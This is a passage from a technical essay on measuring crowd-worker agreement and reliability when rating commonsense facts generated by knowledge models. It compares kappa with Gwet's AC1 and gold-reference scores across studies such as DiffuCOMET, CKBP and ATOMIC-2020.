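Of the 18 pairs, 14 agree, so raw agreement is 77.8%. Nine of the 18 ratings are "valid", so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Fleiss's kappa is (0.778 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.56. Workers A and B agree on five of the six facts. A accepts four facts and B accepts three, so chance agreement is again 0.5, and Cohen's kappa is 0.67.

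Six facts are far too few for a stable result. If worker C had accepted the fact about conferences, Fleiss's kappa would have been 0.775.

### The published values

The table lists kappas from studies of commonsense facts. They are Fleiss's kappas except for ComFact, which used Cohen's.

| Facts rated | Question | Answers offered | Raters per fact | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovaCOMET | plausibility | four levels | 3 | 0.317 |
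| PARA-COMET | relevance to a story | relevant or not | 3 | 0.338 |
| GPT-3's facts (symbolic knowledge distillation) | validity | four levels, opt-out | 3 | 0.408 |
| CKBP v1 | validity | four levels, merged into two | 5 | 0.43 |
| ATOMIC-2020 and other graphs | validity | four levels, opt-out | 3 | 0.46 |
| ComFact | relevance to a story or dialogue | always, sometimes, irrelevant | 2 | 0.51 to 0.71 |

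Researchers usually label the agreement figures they report. West and colleagues call the NovaCOMET figure "fair", and Hwang and colleagues call theirs "moderate". The labels come from a scale by Landis and Koch, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out: 0 to 0.20 is slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. The 0.408 for GPT-3's facts is "moderate" only after rounding up to 0.41. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary, and other researchers have proposed different ones.

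Agreement can be low even when raters are careful. In *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators picked one of eight emotions for the speaker of an ambiguous remark, such as "I'm fine" said with tears. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the type of remark, and Chun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to remarks that have several valid readings.

Gabriel and colleagues defend their kappa of 0.338 for PARA-COMET by comparing it with earlier work, which reached 0.23 for commonsense triples and 0.289 to 0.483 for generated stories. They also report p < 0.001, but that only rules out a kappa of zero, and people who have read the same story should easily agree more often than chance.

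### Why the table is not a ranking

Measured agreement depends on the number of answer options. If one worker chooses "always/often" and another "sometimes/likely", they disagree on the four-level scale but agree once the researchers merge the levels into "accept" and "reject". Papers do not always report whether agreement was calculated before or after merging. For CKBP v1, the published figures fit a calculation after merging. About 51.7% of the facts in its test set were plausible, so chance agreement is roughly 0.517² + 0.483² = 0.501. With raw agreement of 71.5%, kappa is (0.715 − 0.501) / 0.499 = 0.43, which matches the published value.

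But that 0.43 covers only the facts that passed Fang and colleagues' filter, which required at least four of five workers to agree. Five workers form ten pairs, and six of those pairs agree when the vote is four to one, so raw agreement in the filtered set had to be at least 60%. The published 71.5% implies that the workers were unanimous on only about 29% of the filtered facts.

The 28,269 discarded facts probably all split three to two, so that only four of the ten pairs of workers agreed on each. Raw agreement over all 60,000 facts would then be about 57%, and kappa would be about 0.13 if workers accepted half of them. The published 0.43 is therefore a poor guide to how much the same workers would agree on a new model's unfiltered output.

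The ComFact figures are probably higher for a similar reason. Disputed facts got new judgments with more context, and Gao and colleagues recorded the judgments from the round in which a fact's final label first appeared, so the record could omit an early disagreement. Kappa was 0.71 for small talk, 0.67 for ROCStories, 0.56 for film summaries and 0.51 for dialogues from listening exams. The PARA-COMET stories also come from ROCStories, but their kappa was half as high. I think much of that difference comes from the procedure, though the facts differed too.

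Pooling facts from accurate and inaccurate sources can also raise kappa. The 0.46 from Hwang and colleagues is an overall figure for a comparison that included the much less accurate TransOMCS. Suppose each worker correctly judges 90% of valid facts and 90% of invalid ones, and errors are independent. Kappa would be 0.39 for a graph with 90% valid facts and 0.60 for one with 30%. Pooling equal samples from both graphs would raise it to 0.63.

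Finally, some of the differences may be noise. The NovaCOMET figure is based on 200 facts, so its margin of error is roughly 0.1 either way, enough to account for the difference between it and the 0.408 for GPT-3's facts.

### When nearly every fact is valid

Kappa depends heavily on how many facts the raters accept. Here two pairs of raters each judge 100 facts:

| | Each rater accepts 50 | Each rater accepts 90 |
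|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 41 | 81 |
| Only one accepts | 18 | 18 |
| Both reject | 41 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |

Both pairs of workers agree on 82 of the 100 facts. For the pair in which each worker accepts 90, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

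The two pairs of raters may be equally accurate. Raters who are independently right about 90% of facts agree on 82% of them, whatever share of the facts is valid. They each accept half the facts if half are valid, and 90% if all are valid. When all the facts are valid, every rejection is a mistake, and two raters have no reason to make mistakes on the same fact.

This matters because knowledge models have improved. The next table holds the raters' accuracy at 90% and varies only the share of valid facts. The last column shows Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

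| Valid facts | Facts each rater accepts | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 70% | 82% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 86% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 90% | 82% | 0 | 0.78 |

A better model can therefore lower kappa from "substantial" to "fair" without any change in the workers. In their work on GPT-3's facts, West and colleagues report 90.5% "accuracy agreement" with a kappa of 0.408 in one round of ratings, and 88.7% with a kappa of 0.471 in another. A similar effect may explain why kappa was higher in the second round although agreement was lower. That round included the untrained GPT2-XL, from which workers accepted only 45.1% of facts, so it probably had a more even mix of valid and invalid facts.

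The paper does not define "accuracy agreement", but the term is unlikely to mean raw agreement between pairs. Because workers accepted about 81% of the facts in the first round, 90.5% agreement between pairs would give a kappa of about 0.7. The share of ratings that match the majority verdict fits better. With three workers, 90.5% on that measure means 81% of pairs agree, which gives a kappa of about 0.39.

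The mix of answers also accounts for most of the gap between PARA-COMET and CKBP v1. Workers found 34% of the PARA-COMET inferences relevant. If about the same share of individual ratings were favourable, a kappa of 0.338 would correspond to raw agreement of about 70%, which is almost the same as the 71.5% for CKBP v1.

### Gwet's coefficient

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula for K possible answers, where $\pi_k$ is the average share of ratings that give answer k:

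$$AC_1=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

With two answers, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of ratings that are "accept". It is at most 0.5 and shrinks as the ratings become more one-sided. For the raters who each accept 90 of 100 facts, chance agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.78.

The choice of coefficient can change which pair of raters looks more reliable. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1, while their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1. The second pair ranks below the third on kappa but above it on AC1.

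That study also applies Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, which moves the first pair from "moderate" to "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* rejects this practice because values of the two coefficients are not comparable. The objection is sound, because the label improved without any change in the raters' judgments.

Researchers who study common sense have started to use Gwet's coefficients. In *CAVE*, Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025) had three annotators rate oddities in everyday photographs from 1 to 5. Most of the oddities were easy to spot, so the difficulty ratings were lopsided. The researchers therefore measured agreement with AC2, the version for ordered scales, and got 0.76.

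AC1 addresses the complaint that kappa is unfairly low when most facts are good, but it hides how unreliable workers' rejections can be. When 95% of facts are valid and a worker is right 90% of the time, about two thirds of that worker's rejections fall on valid facts. The ratings are then poor evidence about which facts are bad, and the kappa of 0.25 reflects this better than the AC1 of 0.76. The low kappa is a concern for training a critic on single ratings, but less so for estimating a model's acceptance rate, especially if the workers' error rates are known.

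A study of mostly valid facts should report raw agreement and the share of favourable ratings alongside kappa. If the question is yes-or-no, readers can then calculate AC1 from the first two figures.

### One rater or a panel

Kappa measures how well one worker's answers match another's. An acceptance rate is usually based on three or five workers per fact, and their combined judgment is more stable than any one person's. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who publish combined ratings should also publish the reliability of those combined ratings. They define reliability as the agreement, corrected for chance, between two repetitions of the same rating exercise.

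For averages, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts it. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.43, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.29 / 1.86 = 0.69, and the average of five has 2.15 / 2.72 = 0.79. It would take 12 raters to reach 0.90.

Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. The reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of 13. They then repeated the exercise twice on Mechanical Turk. The reliability of a single rating was 0.574, and the averages of 13 ratings from the two repetitions agreed at 0.940. The formula's estimates were close to the measured values even when calculated from only two ratings per pair.

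The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, that any extra ones come from the same pool, and that their errors are independent. If workers share a misreading, their agreement on it counts as reliability. The value of r must also be estimated on the same kind of facts as those being evaluated. If the unfiltered CKBP v1 candidates had a kappa of 0.13, the average of five workers would have a reliability of only about 0.43.

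The larger difficulty for commonsense facts is that the formula applies to averages, while most studies use a majority vote. Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient that measures the reliability of majority votes on yes-or-no data. Two invented sets of facts show how much that reliability can vary. In both, workers accept half the facts, and kappa for single ratings is 0.43.

In one set, half the facts are valid, and every worker is independently right about 82.8% of the time on every fact. Majority verdicts from two separate panels of three would have a kappa of 0.71, slightly higher than the formula's 0.69. In the other set, 43% of the facts are so clear that all workers give the same answer, and any worker is equally likely to accept or reject each of the remaining 57%. A majority vote on one of these doubtful facts is also equally likely to go either way, so the kappa between the two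 panels' verdicts stays at 0.43, however many workers vote. The average of three ratings would still have a reliability of 0.69, because a doubtful fact can score between the valid and invalid ones.

Researchers can measure the reliability of a vote directly by sending a few hundred facts to a second panel and computing kappa between the two sets of verdicts. With three workers per fact, rechecking 500 facts takes 1,500 extra ratings.

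Some important labels came from one worker per fact, so the reliability of a single rater is the right figure for them. They include the 20,000 plausibility ratings behind NovaCOMET and the 10,000 that West and colleagues used to train and test the critic for GPT-3's facts.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

If all five workers wrongly accept the claim that going to the nurse gives a person a headache, they agree perfectly. Kappa and AC1 cannot reveal the mistake because they measure only how much the workers agree with one another.

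Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes a case from another task, in which five crowd workers and three experts rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles for qualities such as coherence. A single worker's ratings had a reliability of about 0.49, and the average of all five had a reliability of about 0.83. But the workers' averages barely correlated with the experts', with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072.

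The workers' ratings were not random, since they varied with the article being summarised, but they hardly varied with which of 16 systems had written the summary. The experts' ratings differed clearly between systems. This does not prove the experts right, and seeing their colleagues' scores before a second round made it easier for them to agree. Still, the crowd's ratings were almost useless for finding out which system wrote the best summaries, despite their high reliability.

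Researchers can check for this failure by comparing the ratings of systems that should differ in quality. The ATOMIC-2020 workers accepted more than twice as many facts from COMET (BART) as from GPT2-XL, so they pass this check easily. They could still be wrong about many individual facts, for instance if they accept whatever sounds familiar and the better model also produces more familiar phrases.

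## Model outputs compared with gold references

An acceptance rate is hard to interpret on its own. If workers find 54% of a model's facts relevant to a story, the other 46% may be bad facts, or the workers may be strict. Researchers often ask workers to rate gold references as well. The gold score gives some idea of how high a good set of facts can get with the same workers and question.

### The DiffuCOMET results

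Gao and colleagues' DiffuCOMET study compared four models with the gold references from ComFact, using stories from ROCStories. Two of the models, Sampling-COMET and Beam-COMET, are versions of COMET (BART) that the researchers trained further on facts for stories. Sampling-COMET chooses words partly at random, while Beam-COMET uses beam search. The two new models, DiffuCOMET-Fact and DiffuCOMET-Entity, start from random numbers and refine them over many steps into a whole set of facts, using the story at each step. DiffuCOMET-Fact refines complete facts, while DiffuCOMET-Entity generates heads, then tails, and then picks a relation for each pair.

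Workers ticked the valid or relevant facts in a list, and the majority of three decided. The last column divides relevance by validity.

| Source of the facts | Valid (%) | Relevant (%) | Relevant among valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling-COMET | 49.45 | 30.20 | 61 |
| Beam-COMET | 74.80 | 42.81 | 57 |
| DiffuCOMET-Fact | 70.00 | 48.27 | 69 |
| DiffuCOMET-Entity | 74.15 | 54.18 | 73 |
| Gold references | 94.79 | 82.04 | 87 |

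Beam-COMET and DiffuCOMET-Entity generated valid facts at almost the same rate, but far more of DiffuCOMET-Entity's were relevant. One of the stories is about Dustin, who wears his baseball cap everywhere. On a family holiday in Chicago, the wind blows the cap into the street, and his father waits until it is safe to fetch it. Beam-COMET generated several near-identical facts about wearing caps, as well as the facts that Chicago has many streets and many neighbourhoods. DiffuCOMET-Entity generated the more helpful fact that people go on vacation to spend time with family. It also generated (safe, used for, keeping things safe), which is true of a strongbox but irrelevant to the story, where "safe" means free from danger.

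### How much of the gap comes from invalid facts

DiffuCOMET-Entity's relevance score is 28 points below that of the gold references. Invalid facts, which automatically count as irrelevant, account for 20.6 points of that gap. Workers judged 25.9% of the model's facts invalid, compared with 5.2% of the gold references. The other 7.2 points come from facts they judged valid but irrelevant, which made up 20.0% of the model's facts and 12.8% of the gold references.

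This count makes validity look a little too important, because repairing an invalid fact would not always make it relevant. If the model's validity rose to gold's level and 73% of its valid facts were still relevant, its relevance score would be 69.3%. The gap then splits as follows:

$$82.04-54.18=\underbrace{(94.79-74.15)\times 0.731}_{15.1\text{ points: validity}}+\underbrace{94.79\times(0.866-0.731)}_{12.8\text{ points: relevance}}$$

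Making the two improvements in the opposite order gives 17.9 points for validity and 10.0 for relevance. Invalid facts therefore account for 15 to 18 of the 28 points, or more than half.

By the same calculation, validity accounts for only 11 to 17 points of Beam-COMET's 39-point gap from gold. Most of the gap comes from true facts that do not help with the story. A better critic of validity would close a smaller share of the gap for Beam-COMET than for DiffuCOMET-Entity.

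### Why workers rejected gold references

Workers judged 18% of the gold references irrelevant, although other workers had already approved all of them for ComFact. Normal disagreement between workers explains only part of the 18%. In the ComFact test by Gao and colleagues, crowd workers had an F1 of 0.95 for ROCStories. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally common, these workers accepted about 95% of the relevant facts, so new workers answering the ComFact question would have rejected only about 5% of the gold references.

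The rest probably comes from the change in procedure. For ComFact, workers judged whether a fact was relevant to one sentence, and 77% of the relevant facts for ROCStories got their final label before anyone saw the surrounding sentences. The DiffuCOMET workers judged whether a fact helped in understanding the whole story. The gold references for the Dustin story include (dad, can be characterized by being, one of human's parents), which is somewhat related to the sentence about his father but seems to add little to a reader's understanding of the story. Several others are slight rewordings of the fact that a cap goes on the head.

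The gold references also include facts that the ComFact workers called only "sometimes relevant", which make up about 9% of the relevant facts for ROCStories. Because workers ticked facts in a list, a good gold reference that they overlooked counted as rejected.

### Whether gold is a ceiling

A score of 82% would be the highest a model could get only if the workers' rejections were all mistakes and they made such mistakes just as often with any other good set of facts. In that case, DiffuCOMET-Entity's score of 54.18% would mean that 66% of its facts were relevant (54.18 divided by 82.04). If all the rejections were correct, that share would be 54%, and a better set of facts could score well above 82%. The example of Dustin's father suggests that at least some rejections were correct. Both calculations assume that workers never accept an irrelevant fact, and such mistakes would lower the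 true share.

The relevance percentage doesn't account for how many facts a model generates. Beam-COMET generated 15 per story, DiffuCOMET-Entity about 12.9, and the gold lists have about 10.6. Multiplying these counts by the relevance scores gives roughly 6.4 relevant facts per story for Beam-COMET, 7.0 for DiffuCOMET-Entity and 8.7 for gold. By this count DiffuCOMET-Entity is much closer to gold, though the figures include rewordings of the same fact and assume the workers saw typical facts.

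### Relevance according to a trained scorer

Gao and colleagues also measured relevance with a program trained on the ComFact labels, which scores each fact's relevance to the story from 0 to 1. They grouped similar facts into clusters, averaged the scores within each cluster, and then averaged over the clusters.

| Source of the facts | Trained scorer | Workers, all facts (%) | Workers, valid facts only (%) |
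|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling-COMET | 56.2 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| Beam-COMET | 65.0 | 42.8 | 57.2 |
| DiffuCOMET-Fact | 65.6 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| DiffuCOMET-Entity | 66.4 | 54.2 | 73.1 |
| Gold references | 80.9 | 82.0 | 86.6 |

The scorer's and workers' scores put the five sources in the same order and are close for the gold references, but they differ more for the models. DiffuCOMET-Entity leads Beam-COMET by 1.4 points in the scorer's results and by 11.4 in the workers'.

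One likely reason is that the scorer had little chance to learn that false facts are irrelevant. Its training examples came from ATOMIC-2020, where most facts are true, so the irrelevant ones were mostly true facts about something else. In every row, its scores are within eight points of the workers' figures for valid facts alone. This explains why it scores the models too high and gold about right, but not why it gives Beam-COMET and DiffuCOMET-Entity nearly the same score, since the workers' gap between them is even larger among valid facts, at 16 points.

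Clustering could account for part of that. Beam-COMET's 15 facts fall into only about five clusters, and a large cluster of irrelevant facts counts no more than a small cluster of relevant ones. If seven of the 15 facts were relevant and formed three clusters, while the eight irrelevant ones formed two, relevance would be 47% by fact and 60% by cluster.

The training data may also have reduced the differences. ComFact has human labels for only about 1,000 ROCStories contexts, so the researchers added about 50,000 more, with facts chosen by a program trained on ComFact. The models learned largely from the choices of a program much like the one that later scored them. A model trained this way can pick up the program's mistakes, and the scorer would rate those mistakes highly.

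I would trust the workers over the scorer here, provided that they rated enough facts.

### How many facts the workers rated

The DiffuCOMET paper does not report how many facts the workers rated, how well they agreed, or whether the differences are statistically significant. The size of the sample matters a good deal for the 11-point lead over Beam-COMET. If the workers rated n facts from each model, and the models' true relevance rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

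$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 200 facts per model, the margin of error is 9.7 points, so the true lead could be from about 2 to 21 points. The lead would be significant with at least 147 facts per model, but only if the facts were independent.

Verdicts on facts about the same story are probably not independent. If a story is hard to understand, or one worker is unusually strict about it, many of its facts will get the same verdict. With m facts per story and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For 13 facts per story and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.48. The margin with 200 facts would then be 14 points, which is more than the lead, and the study would need about 320 facts per model for the lead to be significant. Rating both models on the same stories would help somewhat, because a hard story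 lowers both scores.

The 28-point gap between DiffuCOMET-Entity and gold is much less likely to be noise. With 200 facts per source, its margin of error is 9 points, or 13 with the same allowance for shared stories. But DiffuCOMET-Entity's 6-point lead over DiffuCOMET-Fact could easily be noise at that sample size.

Small samples are common in this field. To test NovaCOMET, West and colleagues evaluated 100 outputs per model on prompts from ATOMIC-2020. Four versions of NovaCOMET scored between 0.847 and 0.861 on a scale from 0 to 1. If these are acceptance rates, each has a margin of error of about 0.07. They may instead be average ratings, which usually vary less, but a spread of 0.014 would still be too small to rank the four versions. The results include no gold score, so they do not show how close any version came to human-written facts.

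### The gap in earlier studies

The gap to gold was smaller in studies that asked only about validity. In 2019, Bosselut and colleagues described COMET's 77.5% as approaching human performance, since gold facts from ATOMIC scored 86.2%. But the average hides large differences between relations:

| What the fact is about | COMET (%) | Gold (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the person | 53.0 | 83.9 | −30.9 |
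| Effect on others | 61.2 | 84.6 | −23.4 |
| How others feel | 69.8 | 86.1 | −16.3 |
| What others want | 80.0 | 83.1 | −3.1 |
| How the person feels | 92.2 | 95.2 | −3.0 |
| The person's motive | 89.6 | 91.4 | −1.8 |
| What the person wants next | 89.4 | 90.9 | −1.5 |
| How others see the person | 77.0 | 78.4 | −1.4 |
| What the person needed first | 85.6 | 82.0 | +3.6 |

The first three rows account for 91% of the total gap. COMET was poor at predicting what an event leads to, but on the other six relations it averaged only 1.2 points behind gold. It scored higher than gold on what a person needed beforehand, although with 100 events per relation that lead could be due to chance.

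The gold score matches the 86.2% that Sap and colleagues had already published for ATOMIC, so Bosselut and colleagues probably reused it instead of collecting new ratings. If so, different workers rated the gold references and the model's outputs, and the gap in scores could reflect differences between the two groups of workers as well as between the model and people.

For ATOMIC-2020, Hwang and colleagues reported 84.5% for COMET (BART) and 91.3% for the graph itself. The model's figure comes from 5,000 completions for heads not seen in training, and the graph's comes from a sample of 3,000 facts.

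The samples also seem to differ in their mix of relations. The 91.3% equals the unweighted average of the rates for the 23 relations, although the graph has 165,590 facts about the uses of objects and only 334 that give a reason for an event. The model's prompts seem to follow the graph's proportions more closely. For example, 378 of the 5,000 prompts (7.6%) were about what could hinder an event, and such facts make up 8.0% of the graph. Equal shares for the 23 relations would have given 4.3%.

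Several of the largest relations have below-average acceptance rates, including object uses (82.3%) and what a person wants next (82.3%). Weighting each relation by its size lowers the graph's acceptance rate from 91.3% to 88.3%. The gap between COMET (BART) and gold then shrinks from about 7 points to 4, with a margin of roughly 2. This is an estimate, since the full mix of the model's prompts could differ from the graph's, but it suggests almost half of the published gap comes from how the researchers averaged.

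### Machine-written facts that outscore human ones

By 2021, a machine-written collection of facts had scored higher than ATOMIC-2020. In their study of symbolic knowledge distillation, West and colleagues generated 6.5 million facts with GPT-3 and used a critic model to discard the least promising. Workers rated 3,000 of GPT-3's facts and 1,000 from the part of ATOMIC-2020 that covers the same seven relations.

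| Collection | Accepted (%) | Size (millions of facts) |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC-2020, seven relations | 86.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 78.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3, least promising fifth removed | 88.4 | 5.1 |
| GPT-3, stricter filter | 91.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3, stricter still | 95.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 96.4 | 2.5 |

ATOMIC-2020's score here is 4.5 points below the 91.3% from the earlier study, but this doesn't necessarily mean the workers were stricter. The earlier study's average for these seven relations, weighted by size, is 87.7%, almost the same as the new figure.

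Sampling error cannot explain why the GPT-3 facts that passed the strictest filter lead the human-written facts in ATOMIC-2020 by nearly 10 points, since the margin of error is only about 2.4 points. But the comparison favours GPT-3, because the researchers filtered only its facts. The critic used for filtering was trained on crowd ratings of GPT-3's facts, so it kept the sort of facts that workers accept. A fairer test would use a critic to discard the same proportion of both collections.

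The strictest filter, which produced the high score, also removed many acceptable facts. Based on the acceptance rates and sizes, about 5.1 million of GPT-3's original facts were acceptable, and the filter kept only 2.4 million of them. Two thirds of the facts it removed were therefore acceptable. This loss is sensible because GPT-3's facts cost only a tenth of a cent each, compared with an estimated six cents for human-written ones.

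The evidence is mixed on whether the filter simply favours bland facts. The share of facts that did not closely resemble another one rose from 68% to 80% under the strictest filter. But even before filtering, GPT-3's facts about how a person feels were repetitive, with about 2,000 different tails in a million facts, compared with about 12,000 in 62,000 for the human writers. An answer like "happy" is right for many events, and workers who judge one fact at a time have no reason to mark it down for repetition.

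West and colleagues then trained knowledge models on the collections and tested them on 1,000 prompts from ATOMIC-2020. Workers accepted 87.5% of the facts from the model trained on the strictest collection and 81.5% from the one trained on human-written facts. The best model was about level with gold, which scored 86.8% in a different round of ratings. GPT-3 scored 73.3% in the same round as the trained models, 5 points less than before, which the researchers attribute to different raters and events. A shift that large could hide or create a lead of a few points over gold.

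### Facts written for the same conversation

Finch and Choi (2024), in *ConvoSense*, avoided the problem of separate samples by comparing machine-written and human-produced inferences side by side. They took conversations and questions from three collections, including ComFact, and had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions. Two annotators from the crowdsourcing platform Surge AI saw both inferences with the conversation and rated whether each was reasonable (made sense, was relevant and was consistent with the conversation) and whether it added anything new. The researchers gave them definitions but no training or examples, to avoid influencing their common sense.

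| Human-produced collection | Pairs | Reasonable: GPT-3.5 / human (%) | New information: GPT-3.5 / human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComFact | 390 | 93 / 81 | 91 / 73 |
| Cicero | 300 | 93 / 88 | 80 / 70 |
| Reflect | 300 | 89 / 91 | 86 / 82 |

Finch and Choi chose their sample size in advance, calculating that about 300 pairs would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, as long as the two inferences got different verdicts in no more than 24% of pairs. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different verdicts. For ComFact, only GPT-3.5's inference was judged reasonable in 17% of pairs, and only the human-approved one in 5%, which gives GPT-3.5 its 12-point lead.

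When the two annotators disagreed, the researchers picked one answer at random. They repeated this 100 times and called a difference significant only if it was significant every time. The lead over ComFact met this standard, but the differences in reasonableness from Cicero and Reflect did not.

The way people produced the inferences probably explains this pattern. ComFact's facts come from ATOMIC-2020, whose writers never saw the conversations, and workers only approved the ones that seemed to fit. For Cicero and Reflect, people wrote answers for each conversation, as GPT-3.5 did, and GPT-3.5 was about as good as they were at producing reasonable inferences. Its 12-point lead over ComFact is therefore better evidence of the limits of retrieving facts from a graph than of the limits of people's common sense.

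Different instructions similarly complicate the scores for new information. GPT-3.5 had instructions to give information that the conversation did not already contain, while Cicero's writers had instructions to use information from nearby utterances. Human writers with GPT-3.5's instructions might have scored higher.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the 94% plausibility in the study by Mire and colleagues suggests that newer models leave even less room for improvement on questions like these. If workers judge 300 facts from each of two models and accept 94% of one model's facts and 97% of the other's, the 3-point difference is slightly smaller than its margin of error of 3.3 points.

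## Crowd verdicts checked against experts

Some researchers have compared crowd workers' answers with experts' to catch mistakes that the workers share. A well-known early comparison, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, favoured the crowd. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid Mechanical Turk workers to repeat five tasks that experts or earlier raters had done, and collected ten answers per item.

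| Task | Items | Ten workers combined | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 | correlation with experts 0.67 | one expert: 0.58 |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | correlation with earlier ratings 0.952 | an earlier study: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 89.7% correct | experts agreed on 91–96% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 94% correct | no expert figure |
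| Choose the meaning of "president" in a text | 177 | 99.4% correct | best program: 98% |

On the last task, the workers' verdict differed from the expert label only once. According to that label, the president of Egypt is the head of a company, which nine of the ten workers rightly rejected.

Snow and colleagues also found that it took four workers on average to match one expert. That figure comes only from the task of rating emotions in headlines, and the number needed varied widely by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, nine for surprise, and even ten did not match an expert on fear. The figure is also based on averaging workers' ratings rather than taking a majority vote.

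The five tasks were also easier than judging commonsense facts. Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought non-experts would find natural and could learn. For the event-ordering task, they reduced an existing scheme of fourteen time relations to "before" and "after". Experts had agreed only 77% of the time on the full scheme, which also covered more kinds of events. The triples in CKBP v1, by contrast, have 18 relations, some of which are easy to confuse. Workers who judge commonsense facts also have no text to check them against, whereas workers who decide which sense of "president" a paragraph uses can usually tell from the paragraph.

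### Experts rejudge the CKBP v1 triples

The closest test for commonsense facts comes from Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*. They found frequent mistakes in the crowd's labels in CKBP v1, although the workers had passed a test and received training. They then had four graduate researchers, who had each worked on commonsense knowledge graphs for at least a year, rejudge a random sample of about 2,500 triples, with two researchers per triple.

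In CKBP v1 as a whole, the crowd had called 51.6% of the triples plausible. The experts accepted only 19.6% of the sample:

| Origin of the triples | Number | Accepted by experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head and tail both from existing commonsense graphs | 845 | 34.6 |
| Head or tail from ASER, a graph of events extracted from text by a program | 1,653 | 11.9 |
| Together | 2,498 | 19.6 |

Fang and colleagues do not report how many triples changed label, but both datasets are public, so anyone could match the triples and count the changes. If the crowd also accepted 51.6% of the sample, it accepted about 1,290 triples, while the experts accepted 489. At least 800 labels, or 32%, must then have changed, and more if the experts accepted any triples that the crowd had rejected.

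If the workers' errors had been independent, the four-of-five rule behind CKBP v1 would have made only about 7% of the labels wrong. The experts disagreed with far more than that, so either the workers shared many mistakes or the experts applied a different standard.

### How much of the fall is a change of standard

The experts applied a stricter rule. In CKBP v1, "sometimes/likely" counted as plausible, so five such answers were enough to make a triple plausible. The experts chose between "always/often", "sometimes" and a third answer for anything rare, false, ambiguous or invalid. A triple counted as plausible only if one expert chose "always/often" and the other chose at least "sometimes", so two answers of "sometimes" made it implausible.

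This rule alone could explain the whole drop. If the experts thought that every triple the crowd had accepted was at least sometimes true, and both chose "always/often" for the same 38% of them, the rule would accept 38% of 51.6%, which is 19.6%. If the two experts chose independently, each would need to pick "always/often" only 21% of the time to get the same result. These figures are realistic because the ATOMIC-2020 workers rated most of the social facts they accepted as "sometimes/likely".

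The experts' written guidelines made the standard stricter still. A triple with broken grammar or an unclear pronoun could get "sometimes" at best, so it could never count as plausible. A triple got the lowest score if its tail merely repeated its head, or if it gave an action where the relation called for a feeling. In one example from the guidelines, a person who is chased by another feels "run". A worker who forgave the odd phrasing could reasonably accept this, since people who are chased run, but the experts rejected it because running is not a feeling.

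The mix of relations explains very little. Fang and colleagues dropped three relations about the effects of events on people or things in general, because most of their triples were broken sentences. These relations made up only 2.6% of the CKBP v1 test set, so removing them could have moved the crowd's acceptance rate by at most about 1.5 points. The sample kept the other relations in their original proportions.

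Sampling is unlikely to explain the gap either. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about 2 points. A different balance between the two origins would not close the gap, because even the better group reached only 34.6%, 17 points below the crowd's figure. The 19.6% also excludes the roughly 2,500 new triples in CKBP v2, which were chosen because a model's predictions on them were confident but possibly wrong.

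The fall therefore does not show that the crowd was wrong about a third of the triples. A cleaner test would give experts the same question and four answer choices the workers had, and count the changed labels before the experts discuss them. With 500 triples, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

### Taking a consequence for an intention

Some of the crowd's apparent mistakes were real errors. Fang and colleagues single out xIntent, the relation for a person's motive, because workers often confused motives with consequences. Both experts rejected a triple with the head "PersonX transfers to university" and the tail "PersonX is expelled from school". Workers on CKBP v1 saw xIntent worded as "because PersonX wanted", so the triple means that somebody transfers to a university because they want to be expelled. Nobody transfers for that purpose, but a student could be expelled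 after transferring, and a worker who notices only that possible sequence will accept the triple.

The same confusion is possible with Hank, who ran out of paper because he wrapped so many gifts but did not wrap them in order to run out. A related mistake concerns xNeed, the relation for what must come before an event. The experts rejected the claim that a person needs to be in decent shape before exercising regularly, presumably because being in shape is mostly a result of exercise.

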